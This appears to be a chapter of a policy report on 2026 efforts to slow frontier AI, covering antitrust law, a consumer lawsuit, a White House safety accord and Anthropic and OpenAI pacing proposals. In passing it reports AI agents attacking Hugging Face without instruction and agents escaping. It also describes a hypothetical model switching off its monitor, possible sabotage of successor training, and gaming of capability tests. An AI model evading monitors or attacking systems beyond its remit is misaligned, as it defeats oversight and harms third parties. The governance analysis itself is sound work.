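Some critics thought pacing was far too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, went through the July letter clause by clause. In comments quoted on the blog thezvi, he asked how security measures and oversight would help against machines that improve themselves. If engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, someone would close it immediately. In July the blog's author thought Soares was too harsh on a letter that needed many signatures.

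The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to about 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when "you need to stop the car!" He repeated the comparison in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, but by then thought 50 had been too generous an estimate.

The comparison works if nobody can see the edge and slowing down doesn't help anyone see it. Amodei thinks slowing down does help, because researchers can learn from the misbehaviour of today's models. Speed matters a great deal if alignment research can keep up at a pace companies would accept; otherwise, slowing down only postpones the fall. Häggström and Amodei mainly disagree about whether it can keep up, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question, because researchers found serious misalignment and also managed to reduce it.

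Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answered that stopping was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states would build AI first and the world would lose its benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A stop would face every obstacle that a speed limit faces, and there would be more to gain from cheating. It would be simpler in one respect, because inspectors would need to establish only whether anyone was training a large model, not how fast the model was improving itself.

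## June to November 2026: whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

Amodei's second step depends on rival companies agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI. In the United States, an agreement between rivals to produce less is among the clearest breaches of antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett noted this difficulty in 2023, when no company was offering to pause. It became practical in June 2026, when Anthropic said it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. By September, consumers had sued four companies over the issue.

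### Agreements and unreasonable restraints

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw many ordinary contracts, because a supplier who promises its stock to one customer cannot sell it to another. The Supreme Court therefore applies Section 1 only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that the defendants made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

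An agreement does not have to be written or signed, and a judge or jury can infer one from what companies said and did. But companies that make the same decision independently have not made an agreement, even if each knew what the others were doing. Suppose a company delays a model after a failed test, and a competitor reads the news and decides to delay its own. Section 1 does not apply to those decisions, but it would if the two chief executives had first promised each other to delay.

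Courts have two ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable. Some kinds of agreement are illegal in themselves, or "per se", because they almost always harm customers. The law firm Holland & Knight puts price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output in this category. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the defendants cannot justify it by explaining their motives or showing that it did some good.

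Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their effects. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition, and the defendants can respond by showing a benefit to competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Defendants often win under the rule of reason and almost never under the per se rule, so the court's choice of rule can decide the case.

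### Why a joint pause looks like a limit on output

An agreement among AI companies to develop models more slowly makes customers wait longer for better ones, just as an agreement among oil producers to pump less makes customers pay more. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) writes that rivals who pause together are, formally speaking, competitors agreeing not to build or launch products. He quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output outright because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

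That case concerned limits on televising college football. The Court did not apply the per se rule, because teams need some common rules to have a sport at all. It weighed the limits' effects instead, and still struck them down. AI companies could argue that their industry also needs common rules, but the comparison is weak because each company can build and sell a model without the others.

Whether an agreement is lawful depends heavily on its terms. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Amodei's suggestions, which include limits on training compute, on the nature of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI, are closer to the first. A cap on compute restricts quantity directly. Requiring a person to approve each experiment an AI system runs would look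 more like a safety standard, although it would also slow the companies down.

### A safety defence that failed in 1978

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered the argument that competition in an industry is too dangerous. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding, which barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap, poor designs and endanger the public. According to Felstead, the Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

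The ruling is a problem for AI companies even if they avoid the per se rule. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but the engineers argued that competition itself was harmful. The Court answered that Congress had already decided that question. In 1990 the Court also ruled against a group of Washington defence lawyers who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees, although they said that better pay would improve the defence of poor clients.

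Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI differently because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a badly designed bridge also endangers people who did not hire the engineer.

Two other differences seem more promising. The engineers' ban covered every project, however safe, but a capability checkpoint would stop only models that failed a test. Companies could still compete on everything else. Engineers also already worked under licensing rules and building codes, while nobody has the authority to decide when an AI model is too dangerous to build. A judge could still reply that Congress should fill that gap.

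The companies might also argue that safety benefits competition, for example because customers would buy more AI if they trusted it, or because a disaster would destroy the market. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned against letting agencies or courts offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefit. The 1978 engineers' case arguably forbids this, the expert wrote, and accepting safety as a justification could lead to accepting many other social goals. No court has decided how the 1978 ruling applies to a pause in AI development.

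### Five ways to slow down

Alaga and Schuett describe versions of coordinated pausing that range from voluntary to legally required. Felstead argues that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit.

**A company that pauses alone** takes little antitrust risk because there is no agreement, as when OpenAI stopped training after the Hugging Face breach. A public offer to pause if others do, like Anthropic's, is slightly riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, acted against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, after its chief executive used a call with stock analysts to signal terms for ending a price war with its main rival. The FTC relied on a separate law that can apply even if nobody has accepted the invitation. Anthropic says it wants safety, whereas Valassis wanted higher prices, but both publicly told their competitors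 what they would do in return for restraint.

**Companies share technical safety information.** The legal risk is low if they discuss only matters such as jailbreaks, attackers' methods and defences. It rises if they discuss release dates, training budgets or what their unreleased models can do, because rivals could use this information to align their plans. This distinction is hard to maintain when the concern is loss of control. If Northgate finds that Heron can switch off its monitor, it can warn Calder without saying when it plans to release Heron, but it can hardly avoid describing what Heron can do.

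**One auditor tests everyone.** Northgate and Calder would sign separate contracts with the same auditor. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, but points out that one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product. Separate contracts also do not fully protect the companies. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a decision against Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers individually to withhold products from discount warehouse clubs. Each maker had agreed on condition that its rivals did too, which was enough to establish an agreement among them. AI companies that would pause only if the others did would be in a similar position.

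A common auditor also needs common thresholds, and whoever helps set them can influence when a competitor may release its model. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* makes this point about the companies' existing cooperation. Other industries have faced the same danger. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical safety code, and the Supreme Court ruled that they were not immune from an antitrust claim.

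**Companies sign a pausing agreement.** This is the riskiest of the five. Felstead thinks a court could treat the companies' promise to one another to supply less as a "naked" limit on output, meaning one that is not part of a wider joint project, and condemn it per se.

If a statute required the pause, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors. The companies could also lobby for such a law together, since antitrust law lets competitors petition the government jointly. But informal encouragement from officials would not be enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and gone along with their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

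### A working pause leaves evidence

Felstead's most important point is that the features that would make a pause effective are the ones that would establish "the existence and terms" of an anticompetitive agreement. In the two-company game, a company facing a danger in the middle range pauses only if it is confident enough that its rival will. Whatever gives it that confidence could also help a plaintiff:

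| Feature of the pause | Why the companies need it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Each can expect the others to stop | It is the agreement |
| Notice of failed tests | Developers of similar models know when to stop | It links one company's restraint to another's |
| Verification | Companies catch cheating early | Cartels also monitor their members |
| Penalties | Cheating costs more than it earns | Members were not free to decide for themselves |

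Antitrust law is therefore the biggest obstacle in the cases where coordination matters most. Companies that would pause regardless of what their rivals did don't need an agreement. The rest need some assurance that the others will pause too, and some also need penalties for breaking the agreement.

Embedded evaluators offer a partial way around this. Holland & Knight note that the first step of Amodei's plan does not require competitors to coordinate, because each company can admit evaluators on its own. If the evaluators publish their findings, Calder can learn from the public report whether Northgate is being careful. This gives the companies some verification without a commitment, which may be enough to sustain existing restraint but would be less useful for starting it.

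### The request for a waiver

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government should mediate talks between companies, or at least enable them, and that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He added in a footnote that some forms of coordination on pace might need government mediation or waivers.

Altman disagreed about the urgency, writing that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start giving people confidence that frontier AI is safe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that they did not need a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On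 AI Safety*. He compared this work to airlines helping one another with safety.

Officials were mostly unsympathetic:

- **Andrew Ferguson**, the FTC's chairman, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion. His suspicion was that the companies wanted to keep out new competitors.
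- **Stanley Woodward**, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more open. He said on 17 September that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting but that none had asked for one. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he also said that officials were considering whether to update their guidance on cybersecurity to cover AI.
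- **Lina Khan**, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products.
- **Jonathan Kanter**, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that companies do not have to coordinate to make safe products, and that real collaboration on safety needs no exemption because "the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

A legal commentary on Mondaq collects these last two remarks along with the others. It also separates two subjects that the public argument often treated as one. Sharing information about technical threats is fairly safe, and so is a company's decision to slow down by itself. A coordinated slowdown is a harder question, and none of the four officials said it would be lawful. Altman and Lehane were probably right that their talks needed no waiver, but Amodei's limits on progress do seem to need one.

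Khan's and Kanter's arguments also leave out part of the problem. A company can make its own products safe, but it cannot stop a rival's agents from escaping. Product law is also a poor fit because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. These are good reasons for a new law, which Khan and Kanter may prefer, but weaker reasons for letting companies make the rules themselves.

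Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but also proposed a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers and smaller technology companies wondered whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

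The scope of the request is also unclear. Amodei's request was narrow, but according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. They either did so after Woodward's remark or went to other officials.

Congress was considering a narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their models' capabilities. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. The proposal would settle legal doubts about warnings like Northgate's, but as described it covers only information sharing, so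 it would not protect an agreement to slow down.

### What existing tools can offer

Without an exemption, companies have to rely on guidance from the two federal agencies, and in 2026 there was less of it than usual. The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors had described how they weighed benefits against harms and had set out "safety zones". According to an article on Mondaq, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market. A similar zone covered joint research if there were at least three comparable, independent efforts outside the collaboration.

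The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what should replace them, and the Justice Department quoted Ferguson as blaming the withdrawal on "spite and resentment". The old safety zones would not have helped the leading AI companies much, because their combined share of any market for frontier models is surely above 20% and the zones never covered agreements that are illegal per se. A 25% limit for joint research, which one group proposed to the agencies, would have the same drawback.

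No replacement guidelines seem to have appeared by mid-November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still updating the guidelines in July, and on 17 November the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI. Most opposed an exemption. One wrote that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred regulating AI directly, arguing that developers had shown they could not be relied on to protect the public.

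Companies can still use three older tools.

The first is the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, which Woodward was thinking of updating. In it, the agencies reassured companies that properly designed exchanges of technical data, such as the signatures of known attacks, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement is a good model for sharing jailbreaks or signs that an agent is evading its monitor, but it does not settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development.

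A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan the company has described. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's experts thought this suited AI safety well, provided the answers came quickly. The agencies have promised quick answers before: in March 2020 they said they would answer requests related to COVID-19 within seven days. A review would be especially useful for the common auditor, where the details of the contracts matter.

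The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the members notify the agencies, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not triple that amount. Holland & Knight describe the protection as partial. The act suits a joint laboratory for alignment research, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, except where needed to protect confidential information. A promise by each company to slow its own training would therefore probably fall outside the act.

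Miller concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an antitrust waiver suggests. This is convincing for testing and warnings, but much less so for agreements to slow development.

Even favourable guidance would govern only the federal agencies' own decisions. Judges may find it persuasive, but it does not bind them, private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. *DOJ pushes back against state antitrust enforcement* (Primack, 2026) describes state officials as having become the country's top antitrust enforcers, to the Justice Department's displeasure. A company can still lose to the states after the Justice Department settles. In the case against the ticket seller Live Nation, a group of states carried on after the settlement, and in April a jury found that the company had broken the law,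 as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported.

### Consumers sue

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which made subscriptions less valuable.

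*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on the executives' public statements and press reports. It contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. Any company's lawyers must now worry that asking whether a plan is legal can be used as evidence against it.

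The plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together. They do not claim that the safety concerns are false, and according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

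The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement is the weakest part of their case. According to Perfil, Amodei committed to slowing the development of frontier models, but he named no launch that Anthropic would delay, and one company's promise is not an agreement. Altman promised to admit evaluators, which each company can do alone, and Musk's reply was three words long. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, but its signatories were asking the government to act, and antitrust law generally protects such requests. The private talks that Lehane described could be more serious. He said they were about safety, and if the case goes far enough, the plaintiffs may be able to demand the records.

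They would also have to show what subscribers lost, which requires estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. But if 20 million subscribers each lost only $1 a month for six months, the total would be $120 million, which antitrust law triples to $360 million. Each defendant could be liable for the whole amount, however small its own part. Felstead had warned in June that the prospect of years of litigation would discourage companies from cooperating, even on projects a court might eventually approve.

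The case was still going two months later. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants.

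## September to December 2026: the White House accord, draft laws and proposed capability limits

Eleven days after four subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, leaders of all four companies signed a joint safety commitment at the White House. It didn't limit how fast anyone could develop AI, so it gave the plaintiffs little support for their claim. Over the next two months, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on development. Anthropic wanted Congress to impose them, while OpenAI wanted the companies to share standards.

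### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, is two pages long, including the signatures. President Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the accord covers today's models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

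Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
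3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the fixes happen.

Checks like these might have helped OpenAI in June, when staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity test but let the test continue. The test later led to the attack on Hugging Face. A team responsible for making sure problems were fixed would have had a reason to follow up.

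The third layer has a gap, because each company decides what its controls are meant to do. Suppose Northgate, the invented company from earlier examples, has staff review Heron's activity once a week. Northgate would pass an audit if the reviews happened every week, even though Heron could do serious damage between them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Northgate and a competitor could hire different auditors, set them different tests and both report success.

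On loss of control, the accord's most specific requirement is that companies ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This plainly responds to the summer's incidents, but "unintended" is ambiguous in those cases. Anthropic had told its models to break into a system, but had not intended the system to be a real one. The accord does not mention models that deceive their developers, resist shutdown or copy themselves, although monitoring for alignment might cover some of this. The companies' 2023 commitments at the White House did mention self-replication. The accord is stronger than those commitments because it covers training as well as release and requires an outside check on the company's own controls.

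The accord has no capability thresholds, no duty to warn competitors and no penalty for breaking a promise. Huang, who had publicly opposed a slowdown earlier that month, could sign it without changing his mind. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

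The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, without fixing how often. Sam Altman of OpenAI referred to this promise on 22 November when he suggested a subject for discussion. On 30 November, OpenAI wrote that it was still making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In September, OpenAI's policy chief had described talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither those talks nor any others had by then produced standards that OpenAI could rely on its rivals to follow.

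Outside evaluation had gone further at Anthropic. Since mid-October, the company has given six METR researchers access to its new models with privileges similar to an employee's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Amodei had promised this before the accord and later wrote that the accord advocated "similar steps across the industry". This overstates the accord, which requires an auditor but doesn't specify what the auditor may see.

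### What a broken promise could cost

The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law as well as antitrust law, could give the accord some legal force. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that makes a public promise and ignores it may have deceived its customers. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) made this argument four days after the previous White House commitments.

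Suppose Northgate signs the accord and tells hospitals that an outside auditor tests its monitoring of Heron, but it has never hired one. The FTC would need to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions, which would be fairly easy. The case would be much harder if Northgate had hired an auditor who did a superficial job, or had signed the accord but never mentioned it to customers.

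A recent case suggests that the FTC can recover little at first. Cox Media Group and two other firms sold an advertising service that they falsely claimed used AI to listen to conversations through people's devices. In August the FTC finalised orders under which the three firms paid $930,000 between them (FTC 2026). Each later violation of an order can cost up to $53,088, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026). The law counts each day of a continuing failure separately, so a single year-long failure would cost at most about $19 million. Penalties on that scale for breaking the accord would be very small for a frontier company.

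The order can matter more than the money, because it gives the FTC lasting authority over a company. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. But that payment came seven years after the order, which is much too slow to stop a dangerous training run.

The FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reported that the agency had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and that it would probably look at harm to consumers from rogue AI systems. In October the FTC subpoenaed both companies for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

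A case about false promises would fit the FTC's current approach better than a case about dangerous models. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to avoid theories of liability that unduly burden innovation. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that the agency has since cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do but has kept pursuing companies that lie about them. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This argument makes sense for misuse, but not for the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody told OpenAI's agents to carry out.

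Enforcement could also discourage companies from making the safety promises it relies on. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, expects the investigation to use voluntary safety statements as evidence. If so, a company that publishes precise commitments takes a larger legal risk than one that stays vague. The antitrust plaintiffs used executives' public statements against them in a similar way. A law that required the same commitments from every company would remove the advantage of staying vague.

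### From mandatory testing to a leaked bill

Amodei had already called for such a law in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that political institutions had to move faster. Anthropic had previously supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that mainly require transparency, but by then Amodei thought transparency was not enough, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models carried real risks for infrastructure and national security.

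Amodei wanted qualified outsiders to test models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic published a detailed framework alongside the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator.

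The framework would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The hypothetical training run described earlier, on 50,000 chips for 90 days, would use about 40 times that many calculations, so the financial tests would mostly determine which developers are covered. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt however capable its model was. The exemption is a reasonable way to spare small firms paperwork, but a model's ability to escape does not depend on its developer's revenue. Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria every year and eventually basing them on capabilities.

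In October Politico published a more modest version, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

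The critics were right to worry about the word "imminent". If Heron switches off its monitor in 7 of 20 tests, that is good evidence of danger but poor evidence that a catastrophe is about to happen. Serious loss of control might come with no clearer warning, particularly if it happened gradually, so a court could be unable to act until it was too late to help.

### Part 2 and the waiting period

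Amodei's second pacing essay, published on 30 November, moved back towards the June position. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) sets out the five parts of his proposed law:

- Companies would assess risks before training models and using them internally, as well as before releasing them, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.
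- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- After training a more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors. Safety and alignment work would have narrow exemptions.
- The authorities could stop a company from training or using a model whose capabilities had outrun its safeguards.

Federal law would set a minimum, and states could pass stricter rules. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). These changes answer most objections to the leaked bill, but only in outline. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei opposes "broad" preemption of state law, which leaves room for narrower preemption.

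The waiting period is the most original part, and its effect depends on how good AI has become at research. While a company waits, its previous model can keep working on the successor. The company therefore loses only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. If the new model does the research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days delays the successor by w × (1 − 1/s) days:

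| Speed of the new model's research, compared with the old one's | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait would barely slow research while AI adds little to it, and would slow it most when each model greatly accelerates work on the next, which is when people would be most likely to lose control. It would also limit AI to building about four successive models a year if each had to wait 90 days before starting on the next, about six with a 60-day wait, and about 26 with a 14-day wait. Evaluators could use that time to check whether a model might sabotage its successor's training.

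This is considerably better than trying to measure the speed of recursive self-improvement, for which companies have only disputed estimates, because an embedded evaluator can read dates from a log. A company that trains one model continuously could still argue that no single version is a significantly more capable model, so the law would have to define when the clock starts. Companies could also use the safety exemption for work that improves capabilities, because some alignment techniques also make models more capable.

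Anthropic announced a trial of a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, and postponed the start of its next large training run from November to January. Amodei described such measures as first steps that Anthropic hoped to formalise over time. He argued that voluntary steps could not be enough, because one company that breaks its promises could put the public at risk even if the others keep theirs.

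He still wanted tighter export controls on China, and the waiting period makes them more important to his plan than they were in September. During a 90-day wait, a competitor outside the law could use its newest model for research while an American company could not.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published a different proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under it, developers would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people and would pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

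The first principle rests on Altman and Brockman's argument that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Most warnings since 2023 had instead concerned models that pursue the wrong goals. Their argument is close to the gradual kind of loss of control, in which people hand over decisions they can no longer check. If Altman and Brockman are right, a company could solve alignment, the problem most safety researchers work on, and still have good reason to stop.

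OpenAI's position had also changed. Earlier in the year, one of its researchers had said that democratic processes, rather than individual labs, should decide the pace. In November the company wanted AI developers to set common standards, although it still left society to decide how far AI should exceed people. Altman had said that rivals need not wait for an antitrust exemption, but OpenAI did not explain how they could lawfully agree on the limits without one, or who would enforce the limits.

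OpenAI proposed measuring capability by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for perplexity on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A lower score means better predictions.

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4 as it reaches them. Their product is 0.04. The fourth root of 0.04 is about 0.45, the typical probability the model gave the correct token. Perplexity is 1 divided by this root, or about 2.24, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, which here is about 0.80. If a better model gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.3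 and 0.5, its log-perplexity would be about 0.66.

Pachocki linked OpenAI's scores to what its models could do:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot predict |

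Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in ability. The change from 47% to about 50% would be no larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki thinks AI could quickly make many discoveries about this kind of training as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would keep up. He therefore proposed that companies agree on a first limit and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

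### Whether perplexity could work as a limit

A limit based on perplexity avoids the main weakness of a cap on computing power, which loses its effect as algorithms improve. If a company trains an equally good model with a third of the chips, the model's perplexity score will still reflect its quality. Developers can also track the score throughout training and stop before reaching a limit, whereas many dangerous abilities become apparent only in tests of a finished model.

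Comparing companies is harder because developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. Outsiders also cannot check the scores Pachocki reported, which were measured on OpenAI's internal code. Microsoft's AI chief said the labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Google DeepMind researchers noted that a low score does not prove accuracy.

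Models that make identical predictions can get different log-perplexity scores, because developers split words into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a 4% chance of coming next. If the first treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity on that word is 3.22. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a 20% chance, the figure is 1.61. Companies could solve this by calculating the score per character rather than per token, and could let one evaluator run every model on the same secret text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in how its models split text.

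Under a limit, a company would also have a reason to manipulate the test so that its model looks less capable than it is, the reverse of its incentive on most benchmarks. Northgate could choose test text that differs from Heron's training data. It could also make Heron less confident in every prediction, which raises perplexity but leaves its first choice of word unchanged. An evaluator could probably catch this with full access to the model, but not from a score alone.

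The most serious problem with limiting perplexity, even if everyone were honest, is that perplexity mainly measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. It does not register later training in reasoning or working as an agent, as Pachocki acknowledged. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models had become far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. If companies adopted a limit on perplexity, they would have a strong incentive to put more effort into the training it does not count.

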